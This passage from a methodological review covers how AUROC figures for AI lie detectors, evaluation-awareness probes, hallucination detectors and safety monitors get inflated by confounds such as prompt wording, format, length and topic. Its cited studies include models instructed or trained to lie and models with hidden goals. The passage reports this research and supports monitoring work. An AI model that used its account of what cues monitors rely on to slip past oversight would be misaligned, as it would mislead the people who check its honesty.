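Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to an adjusted estimate by using a paired AUC, the probability that a deceptive reply scores higher than the truthful reply to the same scenario. This is the AAUC with the scenario as the covariate and one control for each case, so every placement value is 0 or 1 (or 0.5 for a tie).

Detectors trained on DolusChat data were tested on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paired AUC was close to 1 when the models had been instructed to deceive, and at or near 0.5 when they lied without such an instruction. This was true of both models and of detectors trained on either on-policy or off-policy replies. The sample of spontaneous lies was small, but the intervals for their AUC were well below those for instructed lies.

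These results suggest that detectors can separate true from false replies within one scenario, but only for some kinds of lie. They also make the DolusChat probe's steady 0.90 on personas less reassuring, since those falsehoods followed from a system prompt too.

However, some of the labels for the spontaneous lies look doubtful. In one published example, a religious leader asks a logistics system how well it has protected shipments of donations, after an audit found that explosives had passed through its checkpoint. The reply labelled deceptive admits this, and so does the reply labelled truthful, which first claims that every shipment had arrived without incident. The detector scored both replies 0.09, which is not clearly a mistake. If many pairs are like this one, a paired AUC near 0.5 is partly due to the labels.

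### Changes of format

Prompts can also differ in format. Some researchers train probes to detect test-awareness, a model's ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use. The training data usually contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

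She used another language model to rewrite real chat messages as benchmark questions. She used opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as casual evaluation prompts. She also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original chat messages, because the median benchmark question had been more than twice as long. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation.

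| Format | Origin of the prompt | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe has a TPR of 98.8% and an FPR of zero in the usual comparison between benchmark questions and chat messages, but it is almost useless once the format is fixed. Its FPR is 94.5% within the benchmark format, and it flags nothing within the casual format. Devbunova also had the chat messages rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe still classified almost none of them as evaluations, so its cue was layout rather than formal language.

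Training on all four groups seems to repair the probe, but its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. The probe may have learned what MuTual dialogues and machine-rewritten messages look like. A stronger test would use casual evaluation prompts from a source outside the training data.

### Changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models under eight style changes, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English. On the original data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Under the style changes, the mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the means on the other four rose to 0.979 and 0.983.

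Kumar concludes that the probes failed because their training data were too narrow, and the recovery on unseen styles supports this. But the recovery doesn't show that the repaired probes detect lies. The data still contrast prompts that ask for honesty with prompts that ask for deception, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" responses may not be real deception, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie.

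That makes the near-perfect AUROCs on the original data look suspicious. A perfect lie detector would rank the real lies above every control but do no better than chance on the truthful answers labelled deceptive. If 29% of the cases labelled deceptive are truthful, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.86. If 41% are, it would be about 0.80. A probe can reach 0.998 on those labels only by detecting something other than false answers, probably the instruction to lie.

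### When two labels agree throughout training

Some of these failures begin with the design of the training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their instruction probe, whose high AUROCs an earlier section described, on identical statements under two prompts. One prompt asks the model to pretend to be honest, and the other asks it to pretend to be deceptive. The probe uses activations from all but the last five tokens of each statement, so that it can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. The two classes therefore differ only in the prompt.

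Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROCs, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the default prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, and prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. But the researchers picked the best of their deception-specific pairs for each test set after seeing the results on it, so 0.697 is probably too high for new data.

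Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a training set can leave it unclear what a probe's score measures. In his game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. He trained one probe to recover the secret bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the secret bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the data can't determine which of the two the probe tracks.

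With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained a Gemma 2 9B model by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Another probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had hidden the truth.

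The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the variety of its data may not account for all the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a variant where an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe still reached 1.000, though only in the deeper layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but a single-token game is very different from the lies that operators worry about.

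Jayabahu also ran a version of the honest-against-honest test that varied the prompt. He inserted responses that stated no value, and so could not be lies, after both honest and deceptive instructions. The probes still separated the two instructions. A developer can run this check on any detector by inserting the same harmless reply after both prompts.

Another of his experiments shows that the probe has to stay fixed along with the model. Across 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, probes that he retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe trained on a reference prompt ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, even though both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. A researcher who retrained the probe each time could easily mistake a change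 in the probe for a change in the model.

### Detectors that keep their accuracy

Some detectors pass these tests, so activations do contain some information about lying. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts, in both affirmative and negated form. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which makes the true answer both disobedient and unlikely. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.975 under the persona prompt and 1.000 on the compliance test, compared with 0.885 and 0.105 for a probe with otherwise similar training that lacked the added questions.

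Von Klinski and colleagues admit that the perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that cue. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. On all three models, the new probe's average was at least 0.900 in both the original and persona-prompt conditions. Some results were still weak, such as its AUROC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books under the persona prompt.

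*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports high probe accuracy on models trained to pursue hidden goals. It compares each model's lies with honest answers from the same model in the same condition, which rules out the confound that Lin and colleagues found. For one of these models, every transcript also has the same system prompt, and the AUROC is 0.997, or 1.000 when an earlier turn contains a question that triggers the hidden behaviour. In that test, the probe can't have relied on differences in source model or system prompt. But *Telling FIBS* counts an answer as honest only if it is "off-goal", so the lies and honest answers may still differ in subject.

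## How much accuracy comes from length, topic and wording

A model's lies and honest answers can share a system prompt and still differ in length, topic or wording. Researchers often check for this with a baseline that uses only one of these cues, such as a detector that counts words. A monitor may reach an AUROC close to the word counter's without using length at all, so similar scores don't show that the monitor is only counting words.

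### Three findings that are easy to confuse

A researcher who suspects that length matters can find any of the following:

- **Length predicts the label.** Cases tend to be longer than controls, or shorter.
- **The score follows length.** Long transcripts get higher scores than short ones with the same label.
- **Accuracy falls at equal length.** The monitor separates cases from controls less well when both have the same length.

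Only the drop in accuracy when length is held equal shows that length inflated the monitor's AUROC. The previous section's formula for source models, applied to length, implies that a monitor that cannot detect misbehaviour has a pooled AUROC of 0.5 unless length predicts the label and the monitor's score also varies with length.

If a monitor has some real ability, its pooled AUROC may not be inflated even when cases tend to be longer than controls and its scores depend strongly on length. The invented monitor from the case for covariate adjustment gives long transcripts 2 extra points and cases 0.5, and its AUROC at equal length is 0.638. If 55% of cases and 45% of controls are long, length alone has an AUROC of 0.55. The monitor's pooled AUROC is then 0.636, slightly below the figure at equal length, because the noise that length adds to the scores lowers the AUROC more than the link between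 length and misbehaviour raises it.

Two earlier results fit this scheme. Wang and Li used character count to show that the length of a radiology report predicts the label. Kramár and colleagues padded harmless prompts and found that a probe's score can change greatly with length and added code while the label stays the same.

Most research on length is about detecting errors and hallucinations, which is closely related to detecting lies. The two tasks differ because a model can be wrong without lying. But both kinds of detector use token probabilities, activations or the text itself, and researchers usually grade both by AUROC.

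### Length as a detector of wrong answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several hallucination detectors with a baseline that uses only answer length. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-Mini judged the answers and counted refusals as wrong.

The perplexity detector measures how improbable the tokens of an answer are, on average, under the model that generated it. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between several answers to the same question, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary between those answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets.

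| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, average length did better than perplexity and Eigenscore, and came within 0.02 of semantic entropy. On Llama, all three detectors beat the length of the single answer by at least 0.07. Length predicts the label in these datasets, so anyone proposing a new detector for them should report a length baseline.

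The scores also correlate with length. For Eigenscore, the correlation was 0.826 on Llama and 0.894 on Mistral. For perplexity, it was 0.841 on Llama and −0.423 on Mistral. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that such methods may mainly detect variation in length.

These correlations don't settle how accurate the detectors would be at equal length, or even whether they would get worse. For a rough idea, suppose that half of the answers are wrong, and that scores and lengths are normally distributed among right and wrong answers, with the same spread and correlation in both groups. The published figures would then imply the following:

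| Detector | Correlation with length | Pooled AUROC | Implied AUROC at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore on Mistral | 0.894 | 0.694 | about 0.55 |
| Perplexity on Llama | 0.841 | 0.784 | about 0.77 |
| Perplexity on Mistral | −0.423 | 0.635 | about 0.77 |

Eigenscore on Mistral would lose most of its apparent accuracy. Perplexity on Llama would lose almost none, even though its correlation with length is nearly as high, because it is much more accurate than length alone. Perplexity on Mistral would improve, because wrong answers tend to be longer and longer answers tend to have lower perplexity, so differences in length make wrong answers harder to detect. Real scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, and these estimates can't replace a direct comparison of answers of equal length.

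### Labels that depend on length

An AUROC is reliable only if its labels are accurate. In question-answering tests, researchers often use a program to label each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Its F1 version is the harmonic mean of the share of the reference and the share of the answer that this sequence covers, so extra words lower the score. For example, a correct twelve-word answer that contains a two-word reference scores 0.286. This is below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the program labels the answer wrong.

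*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows when such errors distort a comparison between detectors. Let A be a detector's true AUROC, p the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong.

To calculate the measured AUROC, take one answer labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Both labels are right with probability p × q, and the detector then ranks the pair as the labels require with probability A. Both labels are mistaken with probability (1 − p) × (1 − q), and the detector then agrees with them with probability 1 − A. In the remaining pairs, the two answers have the same true label, so the detector agrees with the labels half the time. This reasoning assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score among answers with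 the same true label. Adding up the terms and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

With p and q both at 0.9, for example, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Random labelling errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change how the detectors rank as long as p + q is above 1.

The assumption fails if the labels and the score are both biased by length. The probabilities in the calculation are then no longer A, 1 − A and one half, and they differ between detectors. A detector appears more accurate than it is if it gives high scores to the same correct answers that the program wrongly marks as errors.

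Suppose that half of all answers are long, and that half of the answers at each length are wrong. Length then has a true AUROC of 0.5. The program marks every wrong answer as wrong, but it also marks 40% of the long correct answers as wrong. Long answers make up 58% of those labelled wrong and 38% of those labelled correct, so length has a measured AUROC of 0.60. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.60 would have a measured AUROC of 0.58. A word counter would therefore rank above this detector, even though it cannot detect errors.

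Santilli and colleagues then tested for this effect using eight detection methods, four datasets, four models and seven ways of labelling the answers. The labels came from word overlap, embedding similarity or a language model acting as a judge. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labels. Length baselines were competitive under the labels based on word overlap and embeddings, but came last under the language-model judges. On 450 answers that people also assessed, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human annotators.

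In *The Illusion of Progress*, changing the labels had a large effect on some detectors. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-Mini's labels. That is a drop of 31%; the published figure of 45.9% was calculated relative to the lower AUROC. For Llama's answers to TriviaQA, the same change of labels raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789.

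Another experiment in the same paper lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating sentences, which added no information. The measured AUROC on NQ-Open still rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, which is good evidence that the evaluation rewarded length.

These experiments show that a detector's score and its labels can share a bias. Neither paper compares answers of equal length, so neither measures how much accuracy would remain without differences in length. If length is the only factor the score and labels share, this comparison would also remove the distortion from the labels, except for the general pull of measured accuracy towards 0.5.

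Better labels alone don't remove the effect of length, because wrong answers may really be longer. In the first table of this section, where GPT-4o-Mini provided the labels, the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.67 on Llama and 0.69 on Mistral. A language-model judge may also have its own biases. Santilli and colleagues suggest vocabulary and writing style as possible examples, and warn against using the same language model in the judge and the detector. Prompted monitors are especially prone to this problem, because one language model produces the score and another, perhaps with similar biases, often produces the label.

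### Comparing answers of similar length

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, using 46 scores meant to measure a model's uncertainty. For the length analysis, they used RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied documents. Human annotators had marked every passage that the documents contradicted or didn't support, which avoids the problem of automatic labels. Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained at least one such passage.

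Each model's 1,959 responses were sorted by length into five groups of about equal size. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of responses in the shortest group contained a hallucination, compared with 85% in the longest. When a hallucinated response from one of these two groups is paired with a faithful response from the other, the hallucinated response is longer in about 15 of every 16 pairs, so a score that rises with length ranks nearly all of these pairs correctly.

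The number of tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.75 on Llama 2 13B, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. Within the length groups, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57. The table compares pooled and within-group results for three of the uncertainty scores. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole response. Claim-conditioned probability accounts for whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning. The attention score is based on how strongly each token attends to itself.

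| Score | Model | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within length groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Sequence probability | Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | near or below 0.5 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | near or below 0.5 |
| Attention score | Llama 2 13B | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.77 |

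On Llama 2 13B, differences in length account for essentially all the apparent accuracy of the two probability scores. On Mistral, most of the accuracy remains after accounting for length, but length contributed something, since the pooled figure of 0.76 is slightly higher than the result in any of the five groups. On Llama 2 7B, the two scores had little accuracy to begin with, because the published averages over the three models imply pooled AUROCs of only about 0.5 for both.

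Sequence probability is vulnerable to length because it multiplies together one probability for each token. Each factor is below 1, so a longer response tends to get a lower value and look more suspicious. Perplexity uses the same token probabilities but averages their logarithms, whereas sequence probability in effect adds them. On Llama 2 13B, perplexity had a pooled AUROC of 0.35, compared with 0.63 for sequence probability, and the difference comes entirely from how the two scores treat length. The 0.35 may itself be misleading, because long responses can have a lower average surprise per token for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

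The attention score adds up a quantity over all the tokens, and its correlation with token count averaged 0.61 across the datasets and models. But on Llama 2 13B it became more accurate as responses got longer, with its AUROC rising from chance in some groups to 0.77. The pooled AUROC of 0.69 doesn't show that the score fails on some responses and does fairly well on others.

Token count still scores 0.54 to 0.57 within the groups, so these comparisons don't hold length completely fixed. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, and grouping by length doesn't hold the type of task fixed. A score could therefore still gain accuracy by detecting a task in which hallucinations are common.

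Agnimo and colleagues couldn't repeat the analysis on two other datasets because too many responses had reached the maximum length. On one of them, which consists of questions about things that don't exist, token count and the attention score both had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 2 13B. That is a reason to suspect that length explains the attention score's accuracy, but most of the responses vary too little in length to tell what the score adds beyond it.

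### Building a test set with matched lengths

Researchers can also select examples so that length no longer predicts the label. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, did this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using passages from a search system. They generated faithful answers normally. For the hallucinated answers, they asked the model to make one small unsupported change, such as a different name or date, and kept the result if a language-model judge considered it unsupported. They then matched the two kinds of answer by word count.

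After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, while perplexity had an AUROC between 0.811 and 0.908. Length barely predicts the label in these test sets, so it can't explain perplexity's accuracy.

Ansari and Agrahari show that perplexity carries a strong signal without help from length, but they give no AUROC for perplexity before matching, so we can't tell whether length had inflated it. Length can still add noise to the scores after matching, as explained in the case for covariate adjustment, so the accuracy at any one length might be higher than the matched AUROC.

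The model produced these hallucinations by following an instruction to change a detail, but perplexity measures how likely the answer is without that instruction. An answer with a deliberately altered date, for example, should look improbable. Perplexity may therefore be detecting the edit rather than the features of a mistake the model would make by itself.

The results on other data fit this explanation. On 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584. A score that combined perplexity with two other measures of token probability and the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the passages had an average of 0.643. In another test, the models received only the top search result and made their own errors. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.285 for one combination of model and dataset and 0.200 for another. These samples had only 29 and 7 supported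 answers, but both 95% intervals lie entirely below 0.5.

Ansari and Agrahari attribute the reversal to missing evidence. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, a model can answer from its own knowledge and assign its unsupported claim a high probability. With two passages instead of one, the AUROCs rose to 0.754 and 0.757. So accuracy on a test set with no length cue can still be a poor predictor of accuracy on naturally occurring errors.

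### What the request gives away

A monitor that looks for harmful behaviour can gain accuracy from the topic of the request. The clearest evidence comes from Schwarz's matched pairs, described in the case for pooled accuracy. Accuracy fell when topic and phrasing were held nearly fixed, although the harmless requests in the pairs may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mainly present a method for steering reasoning models away from harmful output, but they also trained linear probes to predict whether the model's reasoning and answer were safe. One probe used activations from the last token of the request, before any reasoning had begun, and another used activations from the third token of the reasoning.

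For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, probes applied to the request alone had an average AUROC of 0.801 on data from a source not used in training. Probes applied three tokens into the reasoning had an average of 0.886. The request alone was therefore enough for more than three quarters of the later probes' margin over chance. Activations at a later token still carry information about the request, so the later probes could use the same cue.

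To remove that cue, Zhang and colleagues collected pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning that began with the same request. A classifier that receives only the request gives both members of a pair the same score. The cases and controls therefore have identical sets of scores, so the classifier's AUROC must be exactly 0.5. The table shows results for 46 test pairs generated by an 8-billion-parameter model.

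| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the request | 0.500 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.500 |
| Activations early in the reasoning | 0.698 |
| Length alone | 0.826 |
| Words of the reasoning | 0.966 |

The early activations contain some information beyond the request, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 46 pairs. The 95% interval is roughly 0.59 to 0.81 if the traces are treated as independent. In a second set, with reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model, early activations had an AUROC of 0.719 or 0.789, depending on which model supplied the activations.

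The difference between the probe's 0.886 and 0.698 does not measure the effect of fixing the request. The two figures come from different datasets, and the first is an average over the model's layers, while the second is for a probe chosen on validation data. The 0.698 also comes from comparing traces across different requests. A paired AUC, like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues used, could well be higher, because differences between requests would no longer add noise.

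### Wording as a cue and as evidence

Length and word counts both did much better than the activations in this test. The word-based classifier used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. It uses neither word order nor the model's internal state. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that they have not shown the activation signal to be cleaner than surface features.

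But these baselines show only that length and wording predict the label. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the probe's score follows either cue, or whether its accuracy falls among traces of similar length. The comparison is also uneven, because the word-based classifier used the text of the reasoning, while the probe used activations from the start of that reasoning, before the model had written most of the words the classifier relied on.

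Wording is harder to classify as a nuisance than length is. Reasoning that explains how to cause harm is unsafe because of what its words mean, so a classifier that responds to those words may be responding to the misbehaviour itself. A stock phrase that just happens to be common in one source of training data is more clearly a nuisance.

The same paper contains an example of the stock-phrase problem. Some of its data sources contained only safe reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues combined them with unsafe reasoning from another source. In two of these combinations, a probe for the 8-billion-parameter model had AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.995 at the first token of the reasoning, about 0.12 and 0.09 higher than from the request alone. A single token can't contain a harmful plan, and the researchers attribute the near-perfect scores to differences in source or format. They also warn that these two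 results inflate the average of 0.927 over all six combinations, which a reader might otherwise take as evidence that the probes work well on new data.

Researchers could test whether a probe relies on stock openings by giving the word-based classifier only the opening tokens available to the probe, then comparing safe and unsafe traces that begin with the same words. If the probe still separated them, its accuracy could not come from a stock opening. The test cannot hold all wording fixed, because safe and unsafe reasoning would then be the same text.

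## Which covariates to adjust for, and when adjustment fails

Lies in a test set may be longer than honest replies because a researcher used different prompts to produce them, or because lying takes more words. The data, the pooled AUROC and the adjusted AUROC can look the same in both cases, so a developer has to know why the lies are longer to decide which AUROC to trust.

### Three roles for length

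When length differs between cases and controls only because of how the data were collected, adjustment is the right correction. A medical example is prolactin, a hormone that earlier research had reported as a test for ovarian cancer with a TPR above 90% and an FPR below 2%. Thorpe, Duan and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Blood Collection Conditions on Ovarian Cancer Serum Markers*, suspected that differences in blood collection explained this result. Researchers often collect cancer patients' blood in the operating theatre, after anaesthesia, and healthy women's blood at a clinic.

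Median prolactin was 9.9 ng/mL in healthy women and 99.2 ng/mL in cancer patients about to have surgery. But it was 108.1 in women about to have surgery whose ovaries turned out to be normal, and only 10.8 in cancer patients who gave blood at a clinic 1 to 39 days before their operation. When Thorpe and colleagues compared only clinic samples, prolactin's AUROC was 0.497. CA 125, an established marker, distinguished cancer patients from healthy women in both settings.

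Suppose that lying itself makes replies longer, perhaps because the model invents supporting details. In the hypothetical example from the case for covariate adjustment, 80% of cases and 20% of controls were long, the pooled AUROC was 0.825 and the AAUC was 0.638. These figures are the same whatever made the cases long. If the cases were long because of how the dataset was built, the 0.825 won't hold for a dataset built differently. If they were long because of the lying, length will help the monitor wherever lying has the same effect, and the AAUC leaves out a real part of the monitor's ability to flag lies.

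Adjusting for a consequence of lying can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is, a problem known as collider bias. Suppose that half of all questions are hard, that the model lies equally often on hard and easy ones, and that a reply is long if it is a lie or if the question is hard. A monitor that only gives easy questions a higher score has a pooled AUROC of 0.5. Among long replies, however, every honest one answers a hard question, while half of the lies answer easy ones. If we pair each long lie with each long honest reply, the monitor scores the lie higher in half of the pairs and ties in the rest. Its AAUC is therefore 0.75, although it can't detect lies.

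A covariate's role isn't always clear. *Screening for Preterm Birth* had one control group matched to the cases on age and another matched on age and body mass index (BMI). It used only the first group to look for biomarkers, partly because nobody had established whether BMI was a confounder or a mediator (a step on the path to early birth).

For AI monitors, an experiment can help show whether a covariate is a consequence of deception. *Telling FIBS* describes one way to collect honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt. The model answers a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting, and the question is kept only if all ten answers agree. The researchers then add a hint that pushes the model towards a different answer, and resample the hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one answer of each kind. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. If the deceptive answers in these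 pairs tend to be longer, the question and the prompt can't be the reason, so the extra length is probably a consequence of the deception.

Length can also make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it more common, as when a long report contains a single false claim. An adjusted figure is then an average over easy and hard cases. *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature* (Mulenga, Fiore-Gartland and colleagues, 2022) reports a large effect of this kind in a blood test for tuberculosis. The study included 2,923 adults in South Africa, 74 of whom had the disease at the start. Sex, smoking and flu-like symptoms all affected the scores, but adjusting for the factors that affected controls' scores did not change the test's accuracy. The test's AUROC was 0.74 overall, 0.97 in people with a cough and 0.72 in people without one.

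A covariate can have more than one role. For example, a cough is both a consequence of tuberculosis and a sign that the test will detect it easily. Mulenga and colleagues concluded that the test may not be useful for finding people with the disease but no symptoms, the people a screening programme most needs help to find.

A pooled AUROC can also hide a gap like this. The lie detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested was far better at detecting instructed lies than spontaneous ones, but its pooled AUROC was still 0.94 on the smaller Llama model and 0.98 on the larger. At the threshold used in training, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. If its AUROC on the larger model was 1 for instructed lies and 0.5 for spontaneous ones, the pooled 0.98 would mean that only about 4% of the lies in the test set were spontaneous.

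*A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) offers a statistical test of whether the pooled and adjusted curves differ. The test can show that adjustment would change the result, but not that the change would be an improvement, because the curves differ in the same way whether length is incidental to misbehaviour or a consequence of it. It may also miss a real difference if the test set is small. Even when the two curves agree, the paper recommends the pooled curve only if the covariate doesn't affect how well the diagnostic test separates cases from controls.

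### What the score adds to the covariate

An operator who can easily count words may want to know whether a probe improves on the word count, which is called the probe's incremental value. To estimate it, Janes and colleagues fit one logistic regression that predicts the label from the covariate alone and another that also includes the score, then compare the ROC curves of their predictions. Because a model looks too accurate on the data used to fit it, they suggest cross-validation, which tests the model on data left out of the fit.

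Incremental value and the AAUC can be very different, as two hypothetical markers from Janes and Pepe showed in the case for covariate adjustment. The reason is easiest to see in the formulas for their normal model. Let μ_Y be the difference in mean score between cases and controls, and μ_Z the difference in the mean of the covariate, both in standard deviations. Let ρ be the correlation between score and covariate within each group. Among transcripts with the same covariate value, the separation between cases and controls is

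d = (μ_Y − ρμ_Z) / √(1 − ρ²)

and the areas are

covariate alone = Φ(μ_Z / √2)

AAUC = Φ(d / √2)

best combination of score and covariate = Φ(√(μ_Z² + d²) / √2)

The value of d is 0.35 for the weak marker (μ_Y = 0.5, μ_Z = 1.5, ρ = 0.1) and 0.34 for the strong marker (μ_Y = μ_Z = 1.5, ρ = 0.9). That is why both had an AAUC of about 0.60 and raised the covariate's AUROC only from 0.856 to 0.862.

The combined separation is √(μ_Z² + d²), so a small d adds very little to a large μ_Z. If the covariate had the same mean in cases and controls, this d would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.60.

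A score with a poor AAUC can also have useful incremental value. Suppose μ_Y is 0, μ_Z is 1.5 and ρ is 0.5. The monitor's pooled AUROC is 0.5 and its AAUC is 0.27, yet combining it with length raises the AUROC from 0.856 for length alone to 0.890. Cases are longer and long transcripts tend to score higher, so a case with an average score has a low score for its length. The logistic regression uses this by giving the score a negative weight.

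*Joint modeling, covariate adjustment, and interaction* (Kerr and Pepe, 2011) shows that adjusting for a covariate is equivalent to combining it with a marker only under specific conditions. In the normal model above, the AAUC equals the AUROC of the combination only if the covariate has the same mean in both groups.

In the tuberculosis study, the blood test predicted who would develop the disease over the next 15 months with an AUROC of 0.56 by itself and 0.76 in combination with BMI, smoking and previous tuberculosis. To find out what the blood test contributes, a clinic would have to compare the 0.76 with the AUROC of the other three factors together.

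### Matching cases and controls

Researchers sometimes match controls to cases, for example by pairing each lie with an honest reply of about the same length. As in the PSA study, matching removes the inflation but not the noise, so an ordinary pooled ROC curve usually understates the monitor's accuracy at any one length.

To see why, suppose that half the cases and half the controls are long, that the monitor is equally accurate at both lengths, and that long transcripts score higher. At any single threshold, long transcripts have a higher FPR and a higher TPR than short ones. The two pairs of rates are points on the same ROC curve, and the pooled rates lie halfway along the straight line between them. ROC curves normally bend downwards, so the pooled point is below the curve. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* gives a proof.

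When accuracy varies with length, a matched set can overstate the TPR at a low FPR. Suppose the invented monitor has a signal of 1.5 for long transcripts and none for short ones, and half the transcripts in each group are long. The pooled AUROC is 0.607, below the AAUC of 0.678. But at an FPR of 1%, a single threshold catches 14.5% of cases, while length-specific thresholds catch 10.7%. The single threshold catches more because nearly all of its false alarms are on long transcripts, where the monitor works.

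Matching is still useful because it makes the adjusted curve more precise. The analyst has to estimate a threshold for each covariate value from the controls, and errors in those thresholds add to the variance of the AROC. In the formula that Janes and Pepe derive for a covariate with a few separate values, this part of the variance is proportional to

sum over z of p_case(z)² × r(z)² / p_control(z)

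where r(z) is the slope of the covariate-specific ROC curve at the chosen FPR. If the monitor is equally accurate at every covariate value, r(z) is constant and the sum is smallest when p_control(z) equals p_case(z), which is what matching achieves. With 80% of cases and 20% of controls long, p_case(z)² / p_control(z) adds up to 3.25, compared with 1 after matching. An unmatched study would therefore need more than three times as many controls to make this part of the variance equally small.

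*Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013) reports simulations in which matching made estimates of most measures of improved prediction more precise, but some less precise. The gains were smaller with more controls per case. Harmless transcripts are usually easy to collect, so an AI developer may do just as well by collecting more of them instead of matching.

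The main drawback of matching is that it hides how well the covariate predicts the label, which is the baseline for incremental value. The next table shows matching applied to the two hypothetical markers.

| | Weak marker, almost uncorrelated | Strong marker, highly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC, whole population | 0.638 | 0.856 |
| Pooled AUROC, matched controls | 0.598 | 0.542 |
| AAUC, with or without matching | 0.598 | 0.596 |
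| Incremental value, whole population | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Apparent incremental value, matched controls | 0.098 | 0.096 |

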